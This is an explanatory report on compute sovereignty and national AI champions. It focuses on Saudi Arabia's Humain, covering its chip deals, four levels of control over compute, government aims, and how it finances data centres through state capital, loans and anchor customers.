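# National AI champions and compute sovereignty, compared with the American and Chinese models

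## Compute, and what it means for a country to control it

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Most of the companies that design those chips, run the big clouds and build the strongest models are American, and Chinese companies come second. Many other governments now want compute of their own, and some back a chosen company, called a national AI champion, to build it. This aim is known as compute sovereignty, which is a state's ability to decide who uses AI compute and for what, and to keep it running against another state's wishes.

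Saudi Arabia's champion is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia with chips from Nvidia, an American company. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of those megawatts are for an undisclosed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives a target date of June 2027 for that block, subject to final agreements. If it goes ahead, a Saudi state company will use American chips in Saudi Arabia to serve an American firm, and it is unclear which country would control that compute.

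### Chips, training and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally developed for video games and does thousands of multiplications at once.

Developers need such chips for training and for inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, using data to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model each time a user asks it something. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training as bursts of extreme demand on one tightly linked cluster, which an operator can hardly split up or move. Inference is a steadier load that an operator can copy to several places, provided they are close enough to the users. So a country can host plenty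 of inference and still have nowhere to train a large model. Oxford researchers found AI chips in public clouds in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

The industry measures the size of a data centre by the electrical power the site can supply, in megawatts. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the power needed for a cluster of H100s, an older Nvidia chip. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 1,024 chips needs about 1.31 megawatts for the computers alone. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole site's power to the power that reaches the computers. The cluster needs 1.57 megawatts at a ratio of 1.20, which a new building by one of the largest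 cloud companies can achieve, and 2.35 megawatts at 1.80, which is typical of ordinary facilities in hot climates.

That comes to between 1.5 and 2.3 kilowatts per chip. The larger phase of Humain's plan, 70 megawatts for roughly 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, comes to about 3.3 kilowatts per chip. Megawatts therefore indicate roughly how large a site is, but they are a poor guide to how many chips it holds or how much work those chips do. Cruzes puts large AI sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts and notes that training clusters can require hundreds. The American customer's 50 megawatts could support a substantial inference service but is well below what the largest training clusters need.

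### From chip design to user

A chip passes through several companies, and usually several countries, before anyone asks a model a question.

The first step is chip design, which American firms lead. Trends Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* says that Nvidia's GPUs are used to train and run nearly every frontier model (a model at or near the best general ability of its time). This somewhat overstates Nvidia's role, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. Google is also American, as is AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

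The companies that design AI chips mostly do not make them. According to Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025), the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea. The most important manufacturer is Taiwan's TSMC. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

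The finished chips go into a data centre, which needs land, power, cooling and fibre. Its owner may run the computers itself, rent them to a single large customer, or have a cloud company run them and sell processing by the hour. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business. The House of Lords Library, the research service of Britain's upper house, put their combined share at almost two thirds of the world market in 2025. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent come next.

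The model runs on top of the cloud. Some developers, such as OpenAI, keep their best models on servers they control and sell access. Others, such as China's DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. The user, at the end of the chain, may not know where any of this happens.

Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, finds concentrated choke points at every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through hardware and networks to models, with talent and governance affecting all of them. A government that pays for a data centre secures only one part of that chain, and other companies and states keep whatever control they had over the rest.

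### Four levels of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can score high on one level and low on another. The paper does not rank the levels, because which one matters most depends on what a government wants. For example, attracting data centres makes the supply of compute more secure but puts demands on local energy, water and land.

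Each level gives a different state leverage. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains the first two levels through international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, so the host government has jurisdiction over any data centre there. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever the data is stored. If a government invites a foreign cloud company to build data centres in its country, the company's home government therefore has some authority over them too.

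Richardson and colleagues look at operators, the companies that run a data centre or sell cloud service from it, whereas Hawkins and colleagues look at owners. Techstrong.it describes another Humain deal, in which the San Francisco cloud company Together AI will use Humain's chips in a planned 250-megawatt Saudi data centre and give Humain a share of the revenue. Counting by owner would miss Together AI, because the chips belong to Humain, a Saudi company. US companies run 48% of the non-US projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset, weighted by investment.

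At the chip level, the vendor's home government can refuse export permission, which stops new chips and replacements but does not by itself switch off chips that are already running. Buying from several vendors helps less when they share a home government. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Humain already serves customers on AMD chips, but a buyer who moves from Nvidia to AMD still needs US export permission.

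Hawkins and colleagues' scheme ends at the chip. For AI it needs a fourth level, ownership of the model. A data centre can have power, working chips and a friendly owner and still lose its most valuable use if a foreign developer withdraws the model. A developer that sells access can end it at any time. If the developer has released the model's weights, it cannot recall copies already downloaded, though it can withhold the next version.

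Control, as measured by the four levels, differs between parts of Humain's October plan, which sets aside 50 megawatts for the American customer and 20 for Humain's own cloud service.

| Level | 50 MW for the American customer | 20 MW for Humain Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| Owner of the data centre | Humain (Saudi state) | Humain (Saudi state) |
| Chip vendor | Nvidia (American) | Nvidia (American) |
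| Owner of the model | Not public; the customer chooses what to run | Humain or an outside developer, model by model |

Saudi Arabia holds the territory and owner levels for both blocks, and the United States holds the chip level for both. The blocks differ in who controls their use. Humain can decide whom to serve on its own cloud and with which models. On the larger block, a firm subject to American law makes those decisions, within whatever limits the contract sets. The Saudi state could close the site, tax it or decline to renew the contract. Those powers are considerable, but none of them would immediately give a Saudi ministry a running model.

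Richardson and colleagues stress that jurisdiction does not amount to control, because whether a government can compel access or restrict use depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning title and compliance, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing, decide how to respond, and act on that decision. A state can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty if, for example, it owns a data centre but employs nobody who can run the servers.

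### Data sovereignty and "sovereign AI"

Governments often mention compute sovereignty and data sovereignty together. Data sovereignty concerns which state has authority over personal and government records. Singh and Sengupta distinguish it from data localisation, a legal requirement to store data inside the country. Under localisation a foreign company can still manage the data, whereas data sovereignty in their sense also covers the technology that stores and processes it. A Saudi hospital could satisfy a localisation law by keeping every patient record in Riyadh, even on servers run by an American cloud company. Conversely, Humain's American customer might never use its 50 megawatts to process a Saudi record.

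"Sovereign AI" is broader and much looser than either. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as the idea that national governments should develop, control and govern AI for the sake of growth, security and autonomy, and calls the term ill-defined. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that in the name of AI sovereignty, Chile and Taiwan invest in home-grown models for cultural reasons, while France and Brazil build up regulatory oversight. The phrase is also a sales pitch. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that "every country needs sovereign AI", and each of those countries would have to buy the chips Nvidia sells.

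Singh and Sengupta try to make the broad idea exact. They split sovereign AI into data (*D*), compute (*C*), models (*M*) and norms (*N*), the last meaning that AI reflects local languages, values and priorities. Each has a score between 0 and 1, and a country's sovereignty is the weighted sum

*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*,

where the weights add up to 1 and express what the government cares about. Spending raises the scores with diminishing returns. For compute, *C* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*ax*</sup>, where *x* is the money spent and *a* is how much capacity the country gets for it. If the first billion dollars brings *C* to 0.5, the second brings it only to 0.75. The model score also gets a bonus proportional to *D* × *C*, so a country with many chips and little usable data, or the reverse, gains almost nothing from the combination.

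Against sovereignty they set openness, *O*, which runs from 0 (a closed economy) to 1 (a fully networked one). Its benefits grow as *g* ln(1 + *kO*) and its risks as *pO*. If the planner gives sovereignty a weight of *α*, openness the remaining 1 − *α*, and risk a sensitivity of *λ*, the best value is

*O* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*,

as long as that falls between 0 and 1. More openness pays until the next bit of benefit only just covers the next bit of exposure.

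The formula helps show why neither extreme need be best, but it is weak on the question that the Humain case raises. The compute score depends on money and on how well the country spends it, so a billion dollars counts the same whether a Saudi or an American company ends up running the servers. Foreign dependence enters only through *O*, a single number for the whole country. Unlike the formula, the four levels show which foreigner holds which part.

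### Matters of degree

No state controls the whole compute supply chain, so compute sovereignty is a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta point out that the United States, the leader in AI, gets critical minerals for chips from partners overseas, that China has relied on American semiconductor technology, and that the European Union relies on American clouds.

Stanford HAI separates "harder" notions of sovereignty, which aim for self-sufficiency using only domestic parts, from "softer" ones, under which a government accepts foreign suppliers but tries to keep some leverage over them. The hard version is out of reach for most countries. More modest aims fall in between, such as having enough domestic capacity to keep essential services running in a crisis. Brookings recommends a softer policy it calls "managed interdependence", in which a country lists its dependencies layer by layer, spreads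 them over several suppliers and partners, and insists on technical standards that make it possible to switch.

Stanford HAI raises a good objection to the soft version, which is that it can create a false sense of security because the vendors keep their strategic leverage. Diversification addresses this only where the alternative suppliers answer to different governments. A buyer can often arrange that for cloud services and models, with some loss of quality, but it is much harder for the most advanced chips.

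### National AI champions

A national AI champion is a company that a government owns, funds or favours to build AI capacity for the country. It need not design chips or train models, and it may earn most of its money from foreign customers.

The three champions that matter most for the comparison with America and China sit at different points on the four levels. Humain, which the Public Investment Fund established in May 2025, builds data centres in Saudi Arabia and sells their capacity at home and abroad. G42, its counterpart in the United Arab Emirates, has the backing of the sovereign fund Mubadala. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. A sale would make G42 American at the owner level, even though its servers would stay where they are. Mistral,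 a French company, began by developing its own models and has since looked for compute. In August 2026 it pointed to an expanded partnership with Microsoft for capacity in Europe and announced a collaboration with Humain in the Middle East.

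## What governments want from domestic compute

Governments back national champions for several reasons, which require different levels of control. A health ministry that wants national law to cover its patient records may need only a data centre inside the border. A government that wants guaranteed access to a strong model next year needs one that nobody abroad can withdraw.

Few governments expect to do everything themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a June 2026 workshop by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It concludes that countries mostly want to protect their economic, security and cultural interests in a field that America and China dominate, and it suggests "AI agency" as a better name for this aim than "sovereignty".

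### How "sovereign AI" became a policy goal

Nvidia did much to spread the phrase "sovereign AI". In November 2023 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that he made similar remarks in Dubai in February 2024, the month Nvidia launched its sovereign AI programme. In *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Caulfield reports that Huang, speaking in Dubai, advised governments to build infrastructure and told them, "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard."

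Meinhardt and colleagues estimated Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its total, and found 25 countries where it had led or supported the building of what it calls AI factories. Selling to governments also makes Nvidia less dependent on the hyperscalers, the large American cloud companies, which are developing their own chips. In June 2025 Huang told Britain that it lacked its own AI infrastructure, a criticism that *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) called "somewhat self-serving". Other American companies also promoted sovereign AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes OpenAI for Countries, a 2025 programme under which OpenAI is building compute in Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By August 2026 Nvidia had changed the title of its Dubai post from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI".

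Marketing alone does not explain the growth in sovereign AI projects. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts one government-backed project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. CNAS attributes the growth to rapid progress in AI and to anxiety about dependence, much of it on the United States. In February, CNAS (2026) noted the irony that Washington was offering partners its own version of sovereign AI while many of them were pursuing the idea as a hedge against Washington. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) reported in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* that the US order in June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, revived the debate in India and Europe. But the order cannot have started the surge, because the busiest six months in the CNAS index, with 51 new projects,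 were the last six of 2025.

Infrastructure's share of new projects reached 80% in the first half of 2026, while projects to build national datasets made up 5%. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites an earlier CNAS finding that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52% of the infrastructure projects in the index.

### Aims at home

Secure access means being able to count on a capable model even when another government objects. In *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, an interview published in September, Martin (2026) asked Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, what the American cut-off of some models meant for his company. "My open-weight models are the strategy to guarantee sovereignty," Amin replied. He did not rely on Allam, the Arabic model that Humain itself trained on about 4,000 GPUs, because OpenAI has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

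Amin is right that this aim requires control of the model. A downloaded copy provides that control, as long as the country also has working chips and an operator willing to run them, but it does not guarantee quality. Amin says open models are reaching the frontier, while Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, find a narrowing gap on cyber tasks. They also warn that reliance on open models is more exposed to politics than governments commonly assume.

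Governments that want legal authority over sensitive data need less control over the hardware. In February 2026 G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chip company. Joshi reports that Emirati money will pay for it and that Indian rules, including a requirement to store data in the country, will govern it. India can therefore apply its own law to the data without owning the machine or making the chips.

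A local site alone does not keep data away from foreign governments, because the operator's home state may also have a claim on it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will contest any order to suspend service. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies. Governments with this worry also consider who owns and operates the site. CSET lists control over sensitive data among the motives behind technological sovereignty. It quotes President Emmanuel Macron's call in November 2025 for "sovereignty criteria" in choosing sites for large European Union computing centres.

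Models in the national language were an early goal in the Gulf. At the Dubai event in 2024, the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said his country was "moving aggressively on creating large language models and mobilizing compute". India's government supports Sarvam, which develops models meant to cover 22 national languages. Joshi describes one use in health care, where rural patients consult doctors through WhatsApp.

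For this purpose a government needs the model's weights and good local data, but the training can happen anywhere. Most national models whose origin is public are foreign open-weight models that a local team has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own data. CNAS finds that three-fifths of those foreign base models are American. About 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index are now models trained from scratch, and about two-thirds of these have fewer than 70 billion parameters. By comparison, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion.

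Military and intelligence use needs the most control. The United States has been explicit about the military aim. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by CSET, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". The CNAS index includes a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. This puts the company close to the security services but does not show what work it does for them.

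*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with air power. A country that buys its aircraft abroad still relies on a foreign supplier, and one that flies from a borrowed airfield can lose the use of it. By the same reasoning, an army would want a domestic site, domestic operators with security clearance, and a model that no foreign company can switch off. Almost no country can also make its own chips, so the practical substitute is to hold enough to last through a dispute. A domestic site also brings the risk of physical attack, and Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's use of drones against data centres.

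### Aims abroad

The Gulf states also want to export compute. Amin told a forum in February 2026 that Saudi Arabia has the power, land and connections to become "the world's largest AI token exporter" (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia aims to become world's largest AI token exporter*, 2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. According to the Middle East Institute, oil has historically provided more than 40% of Saudi GDP and 80% of export revenue, and the government wants to replace part of that with compute services for Africa and Asia. The UAE has a similar motive. Joshi cites reports that it has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024.

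Earning export income from compute requires customers, power and permission to import chips, but very little sovereignty. A Saudi data centre earns rent even if an American tenant chooses every model and sees all the data. The comparison with oil is limited because Saudi Arabia owns its oil, whereas it or its tenants must import the chips and replace them as they age. A large part of the spending goes to the chip supplier. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of about 75% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, meaning that production costs took only about a quarter of its revenue.

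Governments also want bargaining power abroad. Middle powers are countries with influence in AI but no industry on the American or Chinese scale. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that they should not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026) found the same concern in government strategies on three continents.

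Gulf states try to make American companies depend on them. The political scientist Andrew Leber told Fortune (2025) that Saudi Arabia would become more central to the world economy if it became "deeply embedded in the AI production process for Silicon Valley". Joshi sees the UAE's hosting of American supercomputers and its investments in American firms as a form of insurance. This influence depends on the territory level, where the host country needs something that foreign companies cannot easily find elsewhere. Chatham House, the London think tank, thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient in AI.

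### Where the aims conflict

Renting capacity to foreigners earns money but leaves less for domestic users. "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed," Amin told Martin, and more than half of Humain's October plan is for one American customer. If a Saudi hospital system suddenly needed that customer's share, Humain would have to turn the hospitals away or break a contract. The trade-off is weaker over several years. Lenders want signed customers before they finance a building, so foreign contracts can pay for capacity that would not otherwise exist. Whether Saudi users benefit depends on how much of each new site Humain reserves for them.

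Exporting compute can also reduce a state's legal authority. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. It would create "data embassies", where, according to Reed Smith, customers could store and process foreign data in Saudi Arabia under a foreign country's legal protection. One category, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, would hold a foreign government's data and systems for that government's sole use. Saudi Arabia would in effect be selling other states the legal control that many governments build data centres to get. The draft had not become law when CMS wrote *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

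Working with both the US and China can put a country's chip supply at risk. The UAE first tried to draw on both American and Chinese expertise. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to it because of its ties to Chinese technology firms, and the UAE then moved towards American suppliers. Joshi judges that this replaced reliance on Beijing with deeper reliance on Washington. Saudi Arabia has been freer to work with both. Fortune (2025) reported that Aramco, the state oil company, spoke openly about using Chinese models, yet the US Commerce Department approved the export of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Humain has since built a platform on a model from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. A country can therefore use American chips while working with Chinese developers, but only as long as Washington allows it.

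The goal of bargaining power also conflicts with the goal of exports. A country has leverage only if it might one day restrict the providers it hosts, but customers pay for confidence that it never will. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because providers will then take their business elsewhere.

### Build or rent

The first economic argument against building compute at home is scale. The Tony Blair Institute calls full self-sufficiency "too expensive, too slow". Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, compared with national projects in the low billions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A government that does not try to train frontier models avoids that cost, but it still has to pay to build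 data centers. Amin puts the industry average at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which seems to exclude the chips.

Chips are the harder problem because they lose value quickly and cost nearly as much idle as busy. If a chip costs *P*, stays competitive for *L* years and is busy for a share *u* of the time, each useful hour costs

*P* / (8,760 × *L* × *u*),

since a year has 8,760 hours. Take an illustrative price of $50,000, including the chip's share of the server. Over five years of constant use, an hour costs $1.14. If domestic users fill only a quarter of the time, it costs $4.57, and if the chip is also obsolete after three years, $7.61. A foreign cloud serves customers in many countries and can keep its chips busier, so it can charge less and still make a profit. The same arithmetic pushes national champions to look for foreign tenants.

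Cheap electricity does little to change this. At an assumed five cents per kilowatt-hour, the 3.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's plan cost about 17 cents an hour. The Gulf's advantage is that it can supply power soon, while data centres elsewhere may have to wait.

How fast chips age is debatable. Nvidia has already shipped Vera Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell generation. Yet according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, customers were fully using the installed chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020. Nvidia sells these chips, however, and was describing a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, older chips will lose value faster.

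Price comparisons leave out the risk that a foreign government could withdraw rented access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege granted by the state that produces them. They argue that this access is becoming part of national cyber defence, though they concede that basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions.

The reply is right about the risk, but a domestic data centre removes only part of it. The users who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have lost them no matter how many chips their governments owned. Building at home also requires foreign permission. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A domestic site does protect against a foreign cloud company ending its service, and it provides somewhere to run an open-weight model if a better model becomes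 unavailable.

That argues for a modest amount of domestic capacity, sized for essential services, with rented compute for the rest. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think most states can control inference and data but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. The difficulty is deciding which services need a frontier model and which can use what Stanford FSI calls "good enough" AI. Stanford FSI says governments have often left this question unresolved. The Swiss canton of Ticino has settled it for one task by adapting Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

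## How Humain is financed, built and filled with customers

Humain plans far more data-centre capacity than Saudi Arabia's essential services would need. It therefore has to raise more money than its founding owner wants to supply alone, and it needs tenants, many of them foreign, before most of the centres are built.

### From the state fund to outside money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Humain's main source of money, established the company in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the fund, also became chairman of Humain. State capital paid for most of the company's early growth, but *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that this began to change in 2026. Kurt Davis Jr, a debt and capital adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF had been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign".

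The largest new contribution so far comes from Aramco, the state-controlled oil company. Aramco and PIF signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025 (Al-Eqtisadiah, *Aramco completes the acquisition of 49% of Humain*, 2026) and closed the deal on 1 November 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco holds 49% of Humain and PIF 51%. Aramco is contributing 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, according to the companies' joint release (reproduced in full in Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). It is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets of undisclosed value.

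The cash goes to Humain rather than PIF, so it can pay for construction. If the $2.6 billion alone had bought the 49% stake, Humain would be worth a little over $5 billion. Aramco also contributed assets, which raise that figure by an unknown amount.

A week after the Aramco closing, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes them as the first transactions under an AI data centre financing programme. They follow a January 2026 framework for up to $1.2 billion, meant to help develop 250 megawatts. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for GPUs that draw about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections.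 On those figures, the agreements use just over half of the framework's money but finance GPUs for only a tenth of its 250 megawatts.

Aramco has private shareholders, but the Saudi government controls it, and Infra is a public body. So the changes in the autumn of 2026 mostly affected which part of the Saudi state pays. Private funding is still at the planning stage. Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that Humain wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors for new data centres. Tareq Amin, the chief executive, has also begun assembling a team to prepare a stock-market listing, and aims to list in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

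Davis sees good reasons for the listing, which would bring in capital that Humain never has to repay and, through audited accounts, lower its borrowing costs. But the timing is awkward because Humain would still be midway through construction in 2029, with most of its capital spending ahead of it. Investors would have to value the company largely on sites that do not yet earn anything. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, told Hancock that outside investors also serve to keep Humain close enough to Washington to go on buying American chips.

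### What Humain has announced and what it has built

In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. The joint release in November sets a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 and gives no reason for the increase. Hancock cites official data that put the capacity of all data centres in the kingdom at 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. Humain alone would need about four times the 2026 total to reach the lower 2030 target and more than six times to reach the higher one.

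The announced figures for Humain's agreements with chip companies are also large. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia said in May 2025 that Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GPUs. In November 2025 Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs or related systems across Saudi Arabia and the United States. The October 2026 expansion is much smaller and more specific, with 14 megawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips followed by 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin. Humain did not make clear whether these 84 megawatts are extra or count towards the earlier plans.

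The table sorts the main projects by how far they had got at the start of December 2026.

| Date of news | Project | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia partnership | Up to 500 MW over five years | Announced |
| November 2025 | Nvidia plan for Saudi Arabia and the US | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | Announced |
| August 2026 | Venture with AMD and Cisco | First systems | Operating |
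| August 2026 | Same venture, from 2027 | Up to 250 MW more | Announced |
| September 2026 | Oxagon, Red Sea coast, due 2028 | First 100 MW | Under construction |
| September 2026 | Infrastructure for a new campus | 6 GW when complete | Contractor chosen |
| October 2026 | Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option to reach 200 | Out to tender |
| October 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 14 MW | Announced, first deployments due by the end of 2026 |
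| October 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 70 MW | Announced, subject to final agreements |
| November 2026 | Chips bought with the Infra loan | About 25 MW | Loan contracted |

The rows cannot be added up because the chips in one row may go into a building in another. Still, Humain's targets are in gigawatts, while the construction and chip purchases backed by contracts or loans are on the order of 100 to 200 megawatts.

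The Humain project in operation is its venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco. Evertiq reported in August that the venture's first systems were live and serving customers, which is the best evidence that Humain can take a project from announcement to service. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported the same month that Amazon's cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch within the year. That project would add computing capacity in the kingdom, but an American company would operate it.

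Oxagon is an industrial city within Neom, the $500 billion development in the north-west. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and DataVolt, a data centre developer, had broken ground on 100 megawatts there, part of a 360-megawatt phase on a campus that may reach 1.5 gigawatts. In February 2025, before Humain existed, DataVolt and Neom signed a $5 billion agreement under which a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts would be running by 2028. The date is unchanged, but the capacity due by then is now 100 megawatts, one-fifteenth of the original figure.

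Two other projects are at an earlier stage. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the Al-Saad contract for engineering, procurement and construction at an estimated $1 billion. Humain has chosen a contractor for the 6-gigawatt campus on an "early contractor involvement" basis, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). This means the builder joins before the design is settled and helps work out the cost and schedule. It is a sensible way to start a very large project, but it does not commit anyone to building 6 gigawatts.

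### From megawatts to chips and dollars

The October expansion is useful because Humain gave both the power and the number of chips. For 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, the average is

84,000 kW / 27,000 = 3.1 kW per chip.

At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would hold about 610,000 chips, 3 gigawatts about 960,000, and 6 gigawatts more than 1.9 million. The estimate depends on the chip generation. Humain's Blackwell Ultra phase works out at 2.3 kilowatts per chip and its Vera Rubin phase at 3.3, so 1.9 gigawatts could hold 570,000 to 810,000 chips. If later chips use even more power, the number will be lower, though each chip will do more work.

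The result for 1.9 gigawatts is close to the 600,000 chips in the November 2025 plan. The two goals match less closely than the numbers do, because some of the 600,000 chips would go to the United States and the plan was supposed to take three years. The 27,000 chips in the October expansion are 4.5% of the planned total.

The same method gives a rough cost of just over $50 billion for 1.9 gigawatts. The buildings would cost about $21 billion at $11 million per megawatt, the low end of Amin's figure for construction. The Al-Saad estimate of $1 billion for 100 megawatts is similar. The 610,000 chips would add $30 billion at the $50,000 each assumed earlier. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts G42's first phase in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion for 1 gigawatt. At that price, 1.9 gigawatts would cost $57 billion,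 somewhat more than this estimate.

Humain has far less than this amount. Aramco's cash and the planned fund would together come to $5.1 billion. If Humain put that in as its own share and lenders supplied 70% of the cost of every project, it could build about $17 billion worth, a third of the total. PIF's contributions to date would raise that figure, and tenants who bring their own chips would reduce the amount Humain needs. Even so, most of the money has to come from lenders, who will want to know which tenants will be paying rent before they lend.

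### Why anchor customers decide what Humain can build

An anchor customer is a large buyer whose long contract makes it possible to finance a data centre. A half-empty data centre is poor security for a loan, since the building suits no other purpose and the chips age quickly. Lenders therefore rely mainly on the income that customers have contracted to pay.

Suppose contracts bring in *E* a year after running costs, and the lender wants that income to be *c* times the yearly loan payment, as a margin of safety. Over *n* years at an interest rate *i*, the largest loan it will make is

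*D* = (*E* / *c*) × (1 − (1 + *i*)<sup>−*n*</sup>) / *i*.

A hypothetical 100-megawatt site costs $1.1 billion without chips, and each rented megawatt earns $1.5 million a year after running costs. The lender charges 7% interest and requires income of 1.3 times the loan payments. If one customer signs for 50 megawatts for 15 years, the site can support a loan of about $525 million, nearly half its cost. If customers sign for all 100 megawatts for the same period, the loan rises to about $1.05 billion. Without any contract, the lender has no income to count, and the owner has to pay for everything itself. The length of the contract matters almost as much as its size, since the same 50-megawatt customer on a five-year lease would support a loan of only about $237 million.

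These inputs are assumptions, but they explain why Humain announces tenants alongside buildings, and why a state-backed company that wants to rely less on the state seeks foreign customers. Few Saudi organisations could sign a long lease for 50 megawatts, but a large American technology company could, and its credit rating would lower the interest rate.

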